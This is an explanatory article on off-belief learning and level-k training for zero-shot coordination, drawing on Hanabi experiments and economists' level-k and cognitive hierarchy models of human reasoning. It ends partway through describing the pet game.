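# Off-belief learning and level-k training: coordinating without arbitrary conventions

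## Why agents trained together fail with strangers

Off-belief learning and level-k training are methods for training agents to cooperate with partners they have never met. Both come from multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several programs (agents) learn by trial and error to maximize reward. Agents that share one reward and train together for long enough usually play very well as a team, but they often play badly with anyone else because they settled on private signals during training that no outsider can read. Off-belief learning keeps such signals from forming by having each agent interpret past actions as if a fixed, known policy had produced them. Level-k training is based on economists' models of how many steps people reason about one another, and it builds agents in levels, each a best response to the level below. Researchers have tested both methods mainly on the card game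 Hanabi.

### Hidden states, histories and beliefs

The standard model of such a task is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), in which a team shares one reward but each member sees only part of the state. At each step the world is in some state $s$, and player $i$ receives an observation $\Omega^i(s)$ that may omit most of it. In a turn-based task, one player then takes an action $a$, a transition function determines the next state (possibly with some randomness), and the whole team receives the reward $R(s,a)$.

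One observation is rarely enough to act on, so a player relies on its action-observation history, everything it has seen and done so far. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, write it as

$$\tau^i = (\Omega^i(s_1), a_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, \Omega^i(s_t)).$$

In Hanabi everyone sees every move, so the partner's past actions are part of this record. A policy $\pi^i(a \mid \tau^i)$ assigns a probability to each action given the history. The players' policies together form a joint policy $\pi$, and $J(\pi)$ is the team's expected total reward under it.

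A player also needs to estimate what it cannot see. Its belief, $\mathcal{B}_\pi(\tau \mid \tau^i) = P(\tau \mid \tau^i, \pi)$, is the probability of each full course of events $\tau$, including the hidden parts, given the player's own history $\tau^i$ and the policy $\pi$ that produced the actions in it. The same history therefore supports different beliefs under different policies.

A road example from Hu and Foerster (2019), in *Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, makes this concrete once it has some numbers. A truck ahead brakes as it nears a junction. Does that mean there is an obstacle? Bayes' rule gives the answer,

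$$P(\text{obstacle} \mid \text{brakes}) = \frac{\pi(\text{brakes} \mid \text{obstacle})\,P(\text{obstacle})}{\sum_{h} \pi(\text{brakes} \mid h)\,P(h)},$$

where $h$ runs over "obstacle" and "clear road", and $\pi$ is the truck driver's policy. Say that one junction in ten has an obstacle. If the driver brakes for 90% of obstacles and on 10% of clear roads, the chance of an obstacle rises from 10% to 50%. A driver who prefers to steer around obstacles, and brakes for only 2% of them but still on 10% of clear roads, brings it down to about 2%. And if the driver brakes on the toss of a coin, whatever lies ahead, the chance stays at 10%. The brake lights are identical each time. Hu and Foerster derive the coin-toss result for learning agents in general: when a teammate's actions are entirely random, the belief after seeing an action equals the belief before it.

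The value of a history therefore depends on the policy that led to it. Without knowing that policy, a player cannot determine the distribution of hidden states or the reward to expect from that point on.

### The rules of two-player Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative game in which players see their partners' cards but not their own. Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) proposed it as a test problem for AI in *The Hanabi Challenge*, and it has been the main one for this line of research since.

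The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of 2, 3 and 4, and a single 5. In the two-player game each player holds five cards. The team tries to build one pile per colour, in order from 1 to 5, and it starts with eight hint tokens and three lives. Players take turns, and on each turn a player does one of the following:

- **Hint.** The player spends a token and names a colour or a rank, pointing out every card in the partner's hand that matches. At least one card has to match.
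- **Discard.** The player throws a card away face up, draws a new one and recovers a token. This is possible only when the team has fewer than eight.
- **Play.** The player puts down a card. If it is the next one its colour needs, it joins the pile, and a completed pile returns a token. If not, the card is lost and so is one life. Either way the player draws a replacement.

The game ends when all five piles are complete, when the team loses its third life, or when the deck runs out and each player has had one last turn. The score is one point per card on the piles, up to 25, but a team that loses all its lives scores zero. Comparing results requires care because Bard and colleagues apply this last rule, as the published game does, while much of the earlier research counted the cards played before the team lost its last life. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*,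 call these methods strict and partial scoring.

Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to tell the players both the colour and the rank of each of the 25 cards they want to play. The players also have no separate channel for talking. A team that wants a high score therefore has to make each action convey more information than the rules give it.

### "This card is green"

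Suppose the green pile shows a 1, and a player hears that one card in her hand is green. She can see no other green card. What has she learned?

By the rules, she knows that this card is green and that her other four are not. This is grounded information, meaning what an action reveals by the rules of the environment, regardless of who took it or why. She would have learned the same thing from a hint chosen at random. Nine green cards are unaccounted for (two each of 1, 2, 3 and 4, plus the 5), and only the 2s fit on the pile. The card therefore has a 2 in 9 chance of being playable, about 22%, so she should hold on to it.

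Now suppose the two players have agreed to name a colour only when the card is playable. Hu and colleagues use this example in *Off-Belief Learning*. Under the agreement, "green" also means "play it", and the chance that her card is playable rises from 22% to 100%. The extra meaning is a convention, a shared regularity that gives an action a meaning beyond what the rules make it reveal. A convention helps when both players know it but is dangerous when only one does. A partner who doesn't know the agreement may have named the colour just to protect a green 5, the only copy in the deck. She plays it, the team loses a life, and the green pile can never be finished.

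Even a partner who chooses among legal hints at random reveals slightly more than the hints' literal content. The rules require a hint to match at least one card, so the number of legal hints depends on the hand. Fukushima and colleagues simulated a partner who hinted at random and found that plays failed 0.10 to 0.53 percentage points less often than expected from the literal content alone. This difference is small enough to ignore for most purposes.

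Conventions vary widely in how hard they are for an outsider to guess. Bard and colleagues observe that people who have never played Hanabi will confidently play a card they know only in part, because they reason that their partner would hardly have pointed it out otherwise. A stranger can retrace that reasoning. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that almost always signals a playable card by naming its rank, so that "3" means "play your 3". An outsider might work this out too, since the hint at least points at the right card. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (Yu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of agents learning in training that "blue" tells the partner to play the first card from the left, whatever its colour. Nobody could guess that convention, because "red" would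 have worked equally well.

### Self-play, cross-play and zero-shot coordination

Arbitrary signals of this last kind arise naturally from self-play, which means training or testing an agent with copies of itself or with the partners it was trained with. Self-play searches for a joint policy that maximises $J(\pi)$, and nothing in that objective favours signals that outsiders could understand. This does no harm in two-player games of pure conflict, such as chess or two-player poker, because all optimal policies in those games are interchangeable, as Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) point out in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*. Optimal policies in cooperative games are not interchangeable. Treutlein and colleagues give the example of robots that must avoid a head-on collision. Each training run settles at random on swerving left or swerving right,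 so robots trained together always pass each other safely, but robots from two separate runs have clashing habits about half the time, and then they crash.

Cross-play makes this kind of failure measurable. It pairs agents from separate training runs of the same algorithm. For two joint policies $\pi$ and $\rho$ in a two-player game, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, define the score as

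$$XP(\pi,\rho) = \frac{J(\pi^1,\rho^2) + J(\rho^1,\pi^2)}{2},$$

so that each run supplies the first player once and the second player once. Averaging over all pairs of different runs gives the cross-play score of the algorithm. A large gap between that average and the self-play average indicates that the agents lean on conventions from their own training run.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) introduced zero-shot coordination, the design problem behind the measure. Several designers, such as rival makers of self-driving cars, each build an agent. They can agree beforehand on a learning algorithm but not on the policy it produces. The problem is to choose an algorithm that makes their agents work well together the first time they meet.

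In a game with ten levers, the best choice depends on whether the players trained together. Two players each pull a lever without communicating, and they earn a reward only if they pull the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Agents trained together through self-play settle on one of the nine and earn 1. Two agents from separate runs have probably settled on different levers, so their expected reward is about 0.11. Strangers should choose the 0.9 lever, which self-play never chooses, because it is the only one they can tell apart from the rest without labels.

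Zero-shot coordination is a narrower problem than ad-hoc teamwork, where an agent has to fit in with whatever partners it gets. Treutlein and colleagues illustrate the difference with the same levers. The best response to a random crowd of self-play agents is to pick among the nine at random, since none of them ever pulls the tenth. In zero-shot coordination, the partner has also prepared for strangers, so both agents can pull the tenth lever and get 0.9.

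It is hard to define how much the designers may agree on. Treutlein and colleagues prove that if they may share any algorithm at all, an optimal one can include an arbitrary rule for breaking ties, which is just a convention agreed one step earlier. They suggest that designers should share only high-level ideas, with no common code, parameters or random seeds (the numbers that start a program's random choices), but concede that the boundary between an idea and a detail is vague. Most experiments are much less strict. Wolski and colleagues note that researchers usually run one team's code several times with different seeds.

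### How large the gap can be

The Simplified Action Decoder (SAD) is the self-play method that later papers most often use as a warning. Hu and Foerster designed it because agents have to try random actions in order to learn, but this randomness makes it harder for a partner to infer anything from their actions. During training, SAD therefore lets each agent choose two actions per turn. The game carries out one, which may be random, and the partner also sees the other, which is the action the agent currently rates best. This makes a teammate's behaviour much easier to decode, but does nothing to ensure that anyone outside the team could decode it.

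The 2021 paper on off-belief learning reports that SAD agents average 23.97 points out of 25 in self-play but 2.52 in cross-play. In one pair that Hu and colleagues examined for the 2020 paper, an agent names a certain colour to get its partner to discard the first card, but the partner plays the second.

The figure of 2.52, though, comes from the 2020 experiments, which trained twelve SAD agents, three on each of four network designs, so the agents in a pair often differed in more than their seed. Those networks also differed from the ones used for off-belief learning, and the 2021 paper warns against comparing the numbers directly. Yu and colleagues later trained ten SAD agents that differed only in their seeds and measured a cross-play score of 14.12. A released self-play agent that the 2020 team picked for its good cross-play record scored 20.99 with partners that differed from it only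 in seed.

The problem probably doesn't mostly disappear once everyone uses the same network. When twenty members of a board game club each played one game with that same released agent, the average score was 9.15, even under partial scoring, and 85% of the games ended with all lives lost. Bard and colleagues had already found something related. Their agents of one type converged on nearly identical strategies in every run and would have looked compatible in a cross-play test among themselves, but they did poorly when paired with agents of another type. Agreement between runs can come from quirks of the shared code, so a high cross-play score is weaker evidence than a low one. The size of the gap varies with the set-up, but its existence is hard to dispute, and *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (October 2026) still takes it as the starting point.

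Other-Play, the remedy in the 2020 paper, trains agents while shuffling the labels each of them sees according to known symmetries of the task. In Hanabi, it shuffles the five colours, so no signal can depend on the difference between blue and red. Other arbitrary conventions survive. One agent trained this way used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Treutlein and colleagues constructed a two-round lever game in which players who happen to match in the first round may learn either to repeat their choice or to switch, and Other-Play favours neither convention.

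People who meet for the first time often coordinate by sharing plain facts, assuming the other person will respond sensibly, and reasoning only a few steps about what the other might be thinking. Hu and colleagues built off-belief learning to reproduce this. They asked whether an agent can play optimally, and count on its partners to do the same, without assuming any shared convention.

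## Level-k and cognitive hierarchy models of human reasoning

Since the 1990s, economists have been measuring how many steps people take when they reason about one another. They usually have people play an unfamiliar game with no chance to learn from experience, then work out what each player expected of the others. Standard game theory assumes a Nash equilibrium, in which every player correctly predicts what the others will do and chooses a best response, meaning the choice that earns the most given that prediction. People who have just met often predict wrongly, so level-k and cognitive hierarchy models keep the best responses but drop the assumption that predictions are correct.

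### Guessing two thirds of the average

The best-known test of these models is a guessing game. Everyone in a group picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins a prize. The only equilibrium is for everyone to choose zero, because at any higher number somebody could do better by choosing a lower number.

Level-k reasoning starts from a level-0 player, who doesn't think about the others at all and picks at random, so level-0 guesses average 50. A level-1 player expects everyone else to be at level 0 and guesses two thirds of 50, or 33.3. A level-2 player expects the others to be at level 1 and guesses 22.2, and a level-3 player guesses 14.8. In general, level $k$ is a best response to level $k-1$,

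$$\pi_k = \mathrm{BR}(\pi_{k-1}),$$

which in this game means a guess of $50 \times (2/3)^k$. The guesses approach zero but never get there in a finite number of steps. (These figures ignore the small effect of a player's own number on the average.)

Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, ran the game with groups of 15 to 18 people. Each group played four rounds, with a prize of about $13 for each, and saw all the guesses after every round. For 67 people the target was two thirds of the average guess, for 48 it was half, and for 51 it was four thirds, which pushes guesses up instead of down.

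Nobody with a target of one half or two thirds chose zero in the first round, and only 6% chose a number below 10. The average guess was 36.7 when the target was two thirds and 27.1 when it was one half. With each of these targets, almost half of the guesses were near the numbers predicted for level 1 or level 2, few fell between the two, and only 6 to 10% were at level 3 or higher. For the two-thirds target, Nagel counted guesses from 30 to 37 as level 1 and guesses from 20 to 25 as level 2. Two steps was about the right depth for this target, since the winning number was around 25 and a guess of zero would have lost.

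Over the next three rounds the guesses dropped towards zero, but Nagel found no evidence that people were taking more steps of reasoning. When she counted steps from the previous round's average instead of from 50, two steps remained the most common depth in every round. The guesses fell along with the starting point, and most people still went about two steps below it.

### The Poisson cognitive hierarchy

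A level-2 player in this scheme is oddly sure of herself. She believes that everyone else takes exactly one step, and nobody takes none. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, proposed that she expects a mixture of all the levels below her own. They assume that the share of people at level $k$ follows a Poisson distribution,

$$f(k) = \frac{e^{-\tau}\tau^k}{k!},$$

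where $\tau$ is the average number of steps. Each level is then $\tau/k$ times as common as the one below, so high levels quickly become rare, as one would expect if every further step puts more strain on working memory. A level-$k$ player knows the relative sizes of the lower levels but thinks that nobody reasons as far as she does. Her belief about the share of players at a lower level $h$ is therefore

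$$g_k(h) = \frac{f(h)}{\sum_{l=0}^{k-1} f(l)}.$$

If the average is 1.5 steps, about 22% of people are at level 0 and 33% at level 1. A level-2 player considers only these two groups, so she rescales their shares to add up to one, which gives weights of 0.4 and 0.6. She expects an average of $0.4 \times 50 + 0.6 \times 33.3 = 40$ and guesses 26.7. The table compares the guesses in the two models.

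| Level | Share of people when $\tau = 1.5$ | Guess under level-k | Guess under the cognitive hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 50 (average) | 50 (average) |
| 1 | 33% | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 25% | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 13% | 14.8 | 23.9 |
| 4 | 5% | 9.9 | 22.8 |

In the cognitive hierarchy, the whole population averages about 33.5, so the winning number is about 22.3. The guesses in the last column approach that number because a deeper thinker takes more of the real population into account. Level-k guesses move past it towards zero because each player expects everyone else to be almost as deep as she is. Beyond level 2, extra depth therefore makes a level-k player worse at predicting ordinary people. This is one reason Camerer and colleagues prefer the mixture, though they concede that the simpler model fits the data about as well. Researchers who train neural networks in levels face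 the same choice between responding to the level directly below and responding to a mixture.

Assuming that levels follow a Poisson distribution reduces accuracy only slightly. When Camerer and colleagues let the share of each level up to 7 vary freely, the fit (measured by log-likelihood) improved by less than 1% in four of the five data sets they examined. Their follow-up chapter, *Cognitive Hierarchy*, also supports the assumption.

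### How many steps people take

Camerer and colleagues estimated $\tau$ for 24 sets of guessing-game data and got a mean of 1.61 and a median of 1.30. The estimate was 1.0 for a group of chief executives, 1.6 for high-school students, 2.8 for portfolio managers and 3.7 for game theorists. In one pair of experiments, it roughly doubled when the stakes rose from $1 to $4. Across 60 estimates from other kinds of games, the median was 1.55 and the middle half lay between 0.98 and 2.21. Camerer and colleagues therefore suggest 1.5 as a default for new games.

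They also mention unpublished results for signalling games, in which a player has to infer something hidden from what another player does. The average there was below one step, and they suspect this is because updating a belief about the sender takes more working memory than computing expected payoffs. If so, people may use fewer than 1.5 steps of reasoning in the kind of game where hidden information matters most.

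In Nagel's game, a player could guess near 22 without level-2 reasoning. Two thirds of the average can never exceed 66.7, so she might rule out all higher guesses and assume that the others choose at random from the rest. She would then expect an average of 33.3 and guess 22.2, the same as a level-2 player.

Games with few options have a similar problem. Stahl and Wilson (1995), in *On Players′ Models of Other Players*, had people play games with three options each. They tested for a type with correct expectations and five types of limited reasoner, who differed in how they modelled the other players and how well they could find the best choice given that model. With only three options, different types often make the same choice. Stahl and Wilson almost entirely rejected the level-2 type in favour of a "worldly" type, who responds to a mixture of level-1 and equilibrium players. Costa-Gomes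 and Crawford (2006), in *Cognition and Behavior in Two-Person Guessing Games*, argue that this may have been a mistake.

Costa-Gomes and Crawford designed 16 games to tell such types apart. Each of two players guesses a number between a lower and an upper limit, and earns more the closer her guess is to her own target times her partner's guess. The limits and targets differ between the players and from game to game. Suppose the first player has limits of 300 and 900 and a target of 0.7, and her partner has limits of 100 and 900 and a target of 1.3. At level 1, the first player expects her partner to guess 500 on average, so she guesses 350. At level 2, she expects her partner to guess 1.3 times 600 (the midpoint of her own limits), or 780, so she guesses 546. If she instead rules out guesses that could never make sense for her partner and expects the average of the rest, she guesses 451.5.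 In equilibrium she guesses 300.

The experiment had 88 participants, who got no feedback between games. Of these, 43 matched a single type's guess exactly in at least 7 of the 16 games: 20 matched level 1, 12 level 2, 3 level 3 and 8 the equilibrium. Each guess could take at least 200 values, so these matches are very unlikely to be luck. To check whether they had left out an important type, Costa-Gomes and Crawford tested whether any other participant's guesses explained a person's guesses better than the assigned type did. The test supported most of the assignments to level 1, level 2 and equilibrium but only one of the three to level 3, and left 30 people unclassified.

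This is much stronger evidence for levels than the bunching in Nagel's game, but the behavior of a large minority remains unexplained. Among the rest, almost everyone either stops at level 2 or below or plays the equilibrium.

### Depth depends on the opponent

People may stop after one or two steps of reasoning because they can't go further, or because they don't expect anyone else to. Costa-Gomes and Crawford trained people in a rule, and a large majority of them could work out the guesses it required, including the equilibrium ones. About a fifth of the recruits had dropped out or failed a test before that, so the result overstates what an average person can do, but it still suggests that ability isn't the only limit.

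In *Beliefs and endogenous cognitive levels*, Agranov, Potamites and colleagues (2012) varied what players believed about their opponents. They had 329 undergraduates play the two-thirds game in groups of eight. One set of 91 students played each other and guessed 35.1 on average, with 25% at level 1, 18% at level 2 and 8% at level 3. Another 99 students knew they were playing against economics graduate students trained in such games. They guessed 28.6 on average, and 10% of them guessed below 1, compared with none of the first group.

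Another 85 students played against seven computers that picked at random. Because these opponents really are at level 0, anyone who can reason at least one step should guess about 32, even if she could reason further. Of these students, 49% were at level 1, about twice the share among students who played each other. The difference doesn't show in the average guess, which was 34.3 for the students facing computers.

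The last 54 students gave a guess for each of eight mixtures of computers and graduate students. Their average guess fell as graduate students replaced computers, but only some of the 54 adapted, and slightly more than half seemed to choose at random throughout. People who do reason strategically can therefore show a lower level in one game than they are capable of.

Neither model covers this situation without an added assumption, because its players never expect to meet anyone who reasons as far as they do. Agranov and colleagues assume that undergraduates expect the graduate students to reason one level further than they do themselves. A level-2 student who would normally guess 22 then expects the graduate students to guess about 15, so she guesses about 10. This assumption is plausible, but others would also lower the guesses, and the experiment doesn't show which is right.

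### Is a person's level stable?

If levels depend on beliefs, they may also change from game to game. *On the Persistence of Strategic Sophistication* (Georganas, Healy and Weber, 2015) estimated the same people's levels in two families of games and found no correlation between them. Knowing which of two people reasoned more deeply in one family didn't help predict which would in the other. According to Agranov and colleagues, an early version of the study also let players face the person who had scored highest on a quiz of strategic intelligence. Some players adjusted their choices to the stronger opponent, but neither quiz scores nor estimated levels predicted who would.

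Potamites and Schotter, in *Endogenous Cognitive Types*, likewise reject the idea that people come to the laboratory with a fixed type. They treat a person's level as a choice that depends on what she expects from others.

Defenders of the models can point out that many of Costa-Gomes and Crawford's participants stuck to one rule across most of the 16 games, though all of these games belonged to the same family. Camerer and colleagues never claimed that an individual has a fixed depth. Their model needs only the distribution of levels in a population, and they allow even that to vary through $\tau$. This reply is reasonable if the aim is to predict how a group will play, but it helps less with a single stranger, because how she played one game may be a poor guide to how she will play another.

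### Everything rests on level 0

Level-0 behaviour determines the predictions for every higher level, but hardly anybody has a theory of it. Camerer and colleagues assume that level-0 players choose uniformly at random, and they call this assumption a placeholder. Some evidence from the guessing game supports it. Nagel compared a starting point of 50, the average of uniformly random guesses, with a starting point of 100, where a player would begin if she were ruling out impossible guesses from the top. When the target was four thirds of the average guess, every step of reasoning from 100 stayed at 100, so that starting point can't explain why guesses bunched at lower numbers. Agranov and colleagues describe a separate experiment that recorded people's provisional choices during the first three minutes after they learned the rules. Level-0 behaviour in that experiment was close to the standard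 assumption of uniformly random choice.

The assumption matters even more in coordination games, where players want to match and there are several equilibria. Camerer and colleagues consider a game in which a risky option pays 1 if everyone takes it and nothing otherwise, while a safe option always pays $x$, which is between 0 and 1. With two players, a level-1 player expects her partner to take the risk half the time, so she takes it too if $x$ is below 0.5. With three players, she expects both of the others to take the risk only a quarter of the time, so she takes it only if $x$ is below 0.25. Everyone at a higher level makes the same choice as level 1. If $x$ is 0.4, the model therefore predicts that most people take the risk in pairs but not in threes. This agrees with experiments in which larger groups more often end up with the worse outcome.

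The same assumption gives a bad answer in the lever game from zero-shot coordination, where nine levers are worth 1 and a tenth is worth 0.9. If level 0 picks at random, a level-1 player expects to earn 0.1 from each of the nine and 0.09 from the tenth. She picks one of the nine at random, and so does everyone above her, so two such players match one time in nine, however deeply they reason. If level 0 is slightly drawn to the lever that stands out, and picks it more than about 11% of the time instead of 10%, the tenth lever becomes the best choice for level 1 and every level above, and two such players always match. A small difference in level 0's behavior can therefore decide whether strangers coordinate reliably, and the hierarchy doesn't specify that behavior.

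### Do the models predict or only fit?

A hierarchy with a free parameter and a free choice of level 0 might be flexible enough to describe anything. Camerer and colleagues tested this by estimating $\tau$ on four data sets and predicting the fifth, for each of the five in turn. The mean squared error was lower than that of equilibrium every time, for example 0.034 against 0.204 in one set of matrix games. The difference was tiny in a market-entry game, where people already play close to equilibrium. Best-responding to these predictions would also have earned more than the participants did in all five data sets. The survey *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* also concludes that level-k and cognitive hierarchy models often predict first responses better than equilibrium does.

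The model fails to predict behavior in three of the games from Stahl and Wilson, where many people chose the equilibrium option even though no number of reasoning steps leads to it. Camerer and colleagues left these games out when they estimated a common $\tau$ for that data set. The model also does badly when only two people play the two-thirds game. The lower of two guesses always wins, so anyone who takes at least one step should choose zero. If people take 1.5 steps on average, the model predicts that about 78% will choose zero, but the share in experiments is much smaller. Apparently many people don't notice that having only two players changes the game.

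Alternatively, some of what looks like shallow reasoning may just be noise. *Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies* (2009) describes a model in which people usually pick better options but sometimes make mistakes, and underestimate how well others choose. The cognitive hierarchy model is a special case. The paper's experiments supported the idea of noisy choices, but people underestimated each other only in some games.

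On balance, the models predict well how a group will respond to a new game of a familiar kind. They predict individual behavior less reliably, and they require the modeler to specify how level-0 players behave.

### Starting from what words literally mean

Models of communication have a natural starting point: someone who tells the truth or believes what she hears. Costa-Gomes and Crawford note that writers on deception often begin the steps of reasoning there. *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games* (Frank and Goodman, 2012) applied a similar idea to cooperative speech. Its approach became the Rational Speech Acts model, which starts from a literal listener.

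The literal listener hears an utterance $u$ and rules out every meaning $m$ that would make it false. Her belief is $L_0(m \mid u) \propto [\![u]\!](m)\,P(m)$, where $[\![u]\!](m)$ is 1 if the utterance is true of $m$ and 0 otherwise, and $P(m)$ is her prior belief. A speaker then chooses words according to how well they would inform this listener, and a pragmatic listener works backwards from the speaker's choice:

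$$S_1(u \mid m) \propto L_0(m \mid u)^{\alpha}, \qquad L_1(m \mid u) \propto S_1(u \mid m)\,P(m).$$

The number $\alpha$ sets how strongly the speaker favours the most informative words. This simple version treats all words as equally easy to say. Unlike a level-k player, the speaker doesn't always make the best choice, but it chooses better words more often than worse ones.

Suppose three cards lie face up: a blue 1, a blue 2 and a green 2. A speaker wants to point out one card with a single word: "blue", "green", "one" or "two". Each card is equally likely to be her target, and $\alpha$ is 1. She says "blue". A literal listener gives each blue card a 50% chance.

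A pragmatic listener thinks about what the speaker could have said instead. For the blue 1, "one" would have identified the card for certain, while "blue" would have left a 50% chance of identifying it. The speaker therefore says "one" two thirds of the time and "blue" one third. For the blue 2, "blue" and "two" are equally informative, so she says each half the time. On hearing "blue", the pragmatic listener compares one third with one half and concludes that the card is the blue 2 with a probability of 60%. If $\alpha$ is 2, so that the speaker favors informative words more strongly, the probability rises to about 71%.

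Any listener who knows the words and assumes the speaker is being helpful can work out that "blue" suggests the blue 2, even though the two players never agreed on this. The literal listener also limits what a word can come to mean. If it assigns a card zero probability after hearing a word, the speaker never uses that word for that card, and the pragmatic listener assigns the card zero probability too. This holds at every further level, so "blue" can never come to mean the green 2.

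## Off-belief learning: separating the past from the future

A speaker who chooses words to suit a literal listener can cooperate well with that listener without agreeing on anything beforehand. Off-belief learning extends this to agents that must act as well as communicate. Each agent interprets the past as a literal listener would, and plans for a future with a partner who does the same.

An off-belief learning agent uses two policies. It interprets everything that has happened so far as if all players had followed a fixed base policy $\pi_0$, usually one that picks actions at random. It then chooses its next action as if everyone will follow $\pi_1$, the policy it is learning, from now on. The designers make the assumption about the past deliberately, although it is false because real partners don't act at random.

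In ordinary self-play, agents use the same policy to interpret past actions and to choose future ones, which is how private signals start. Suppose an agent happens to name colours slightly more often when the card is playable. Its partner learns this correlation and starts to play such cards, so the first agent is rewarded for naming colours and does it more. In off-belief learning, agents interpret past actions as if they came from $\pi_0$, which has no such correlation, so this feedback never starts.

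### The update

Suppose it is player $i$'s turn and her history is $\tau^i$. She forms the belief $\mathcal{B}_{\pi_0}(\tau \mid \tau^i)$ about the full course of events $\tau$, as if $\pi_0$ had produced all the actions so far. Let $V^{\pi_1}(\tau)$ be the total reward the team can expect after $\tau$ if everyone follows $\pi_1$. Hu and colleagues combine the two in a counterfactual value:

$$V^{\pi_0 \to \pi_1}(\tau^i) = \sum_{\tau} V^{\pi_1}(\tau)\,\mathcal{B}_{\pi_0}(\tau \mid \tau^i).$$

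The arrow marks the switch from one policy to the other at the present moment. The value is the average of how well $\pi_1$ would do from each possible history, weighted by the belief.

The value of a particular action $a$ follows the same pattern:

$$Q^{\pi_0 \to \pi_1}(a \mid \tau^i) = \sum_{\tau} \mathcal{B}_{\pi_0}(\tau \mid \tau^i)\Big[R(s,a) + \sum_{\tau'} \mathcal{T}(\tau' \mid \tau, a)\,V^{\pi_1}(\tau')\Big].$$

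Here $s$ is the state at the end of $\tau$, and $R(s,a)$ is the immediate reward. The course of events $\tau'$ extends $\tau$ by one step, and $\mathcal{T}(\tau' \mid \tau, a)$ is the probability of that extension if the player takes action $a$.

The new policy favours actions with higher values:

$$\pi_1(a \mid \tau^i) = \frac{\exp\left(Q^{\pi_0 \to \pi_1}(a \mid \tau^i)/T\right)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\left(Q^{\pi_0 \to \pi_1}(a' \mid \tau^i)/T\right)},$$

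where $a'$ runs over all the available actions. The temperature $T$ sets how strongly the policy favours the best one. If one action is worth 4 points more than another, the agent picks it about 55 times as often when $T$ is 1. As $T$ approaches zero, the agent picks the best action every time.

$\pi_1$ depends on values that depend only on $\pi_1$'s later moves, so we can compute it by starting at the last move and working backwards. This gives exactly one $\pi_1$ when players take turns, the game has a maximum length and $T$ is above zero.

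The partner inside $V^{\pi_1}$ also follows $\pi_1$, so it treats the action $a$ as if $\pi_0$ had chosen it. An agent that tries to give an action a hidden meaning will therefore calculate that the partner doesn't respond to that meaning.

### How the base policy cancels out

Bayes' rule shows which base policies keep conventions out of the belief. Let $o^i_t$ be what player $i$ observes at step $t$, and let $\tau^{-i}_t$ be the partner's history at that point. Then

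$$\mathcal{B}_{\pi_0}(\tau \mid \tau^i) = \frac{P(\tau)\prod_t P(o^i_t \mid \tau)\,\pi_0(a_t \mid \tau^{-i}_t)}{\sum_{\tau'} P(\tau')\prod_t P(o^i_t \mid \tau')\,\pi_0(a_t \mid \tau'^{-i}_t)}.$$

$P(\tau)$ is the prior probability of $\tau$, which comes from the environment alone (the shuffle of the deck, for example). $P(o^i_t \mid \tau)$ is the probability of the observation given $\tau$. Only the last factor involves the partner's policy. It gives the probability that a partner with that private history would take the action player $i$ saw.

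Now suppose the base policy ignores the history, so that $\pi_0(a_t \mid \tau^{-i}_t) = f(a_t)$ for some fixed function $f$. The last factor then has the same value for every $\tau$, and it cancels from the top and bottom of the fraction. What remains is the grounded belief:

$$\mathcal{B}_G(\tau \mid \tau^i) = \frac{P(\tau)\prod_t P(o^i_t \mid \tau)}{\sum_{\tau'} P(\tau')\prod_t P(o^i_t \mid \tau')}.$$

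The factor also cancels if $\pi_0$ depends on public information, because every history that player $i$ still considers possible has the same public record.

The cancellation removes any inference from the partner's choice of action, but keeps the information that the action itself provides. In the earlier green card example, the rules of Hanabi forbid the hint for any hand in which that card has another colour. The term $P(o^i_t \mid \tau)$ removes those hands, which leaves the 2 in 9 chance that the card is playable.

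A partner who picks legal hints at random doesn't quite meet the condition, but the simulations described earlier suggest the difference is too small to matter much in practice.

An optimal grounded policy always takes the action with the highest expected reward, given the grounded belief and the assumption that everyone follows the same policy afterwards. Hu and colleagues prove that, as $T$ approaches zero, off-belief learning yields such a policy from any base policy that ignores private information.

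The choice among these base policies therefore doesn't matter. A policy that hints nine times out of ten and one that hardly ever hints lead to the same beliefs, and so to the same $\pi_1$. This avoids much of the trouble that the choice of level 0 causes in a cognitive hierarchy.

### Why a grounded agent still sends signals

An agent that never reads anything into its partner's choices still has a reason to communicate, because it expects its partner to make good use of the facts it supplies. If the partner in Hanabi holds a playable green 2, the agent can name the colour on one turn and the rank on another. After both hints, the partner knows the card is a green 2 and plays it. This uses two hint tokens to gain a point, while a convention might have needed only one.

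Meta AI's *Teaching AI to be more collaborative with humans* (2022) describes a smaller example. Alice draws a card that is either red or blue, and Bob has to guess its colour. A correct guess wins $5. Alice can send Bob the number 1 or 2 for free, or pay $1 to show him the card.

If both colours are equally likely and Bob treats the numbers as random, he guesses right half the time after hearing a number, which is worth $2.50 on average. Showing him the card is worth $4. Even if Alice begins training with a habit of sending 1 for blue and 2 for red, Bob learns as if a random player had sent each number. He therefore never learns her code, and she eventually learns to pay the dollar to show him the card.

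Hu and colleagues point out that agents given the grounded belief as an input but trained in the usual way would still develop conventions, and the belief would lose its meaning. The agents' rewards would come from real games, in which a partner's choices correlate with hidden facts, so they could learn to treat a certain belief as a signal in itself. To prevent this, the learning target must also come from the grounded belief.

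### The pet game

Hu and colleagues tested the idea in a game with a similar structure. Alice sees a pet, which is a cat or a dog with equal probability, and Bob is behind a barrier and can't see it. Alice can set a light to on or off, end the game for a reward of 1, or remove the barrier for a penalty of 5. Unless she ends the game, Bob then guesses which pet it is or quits for a reward of 0.5. A correct guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 10, and the players share all rewards.

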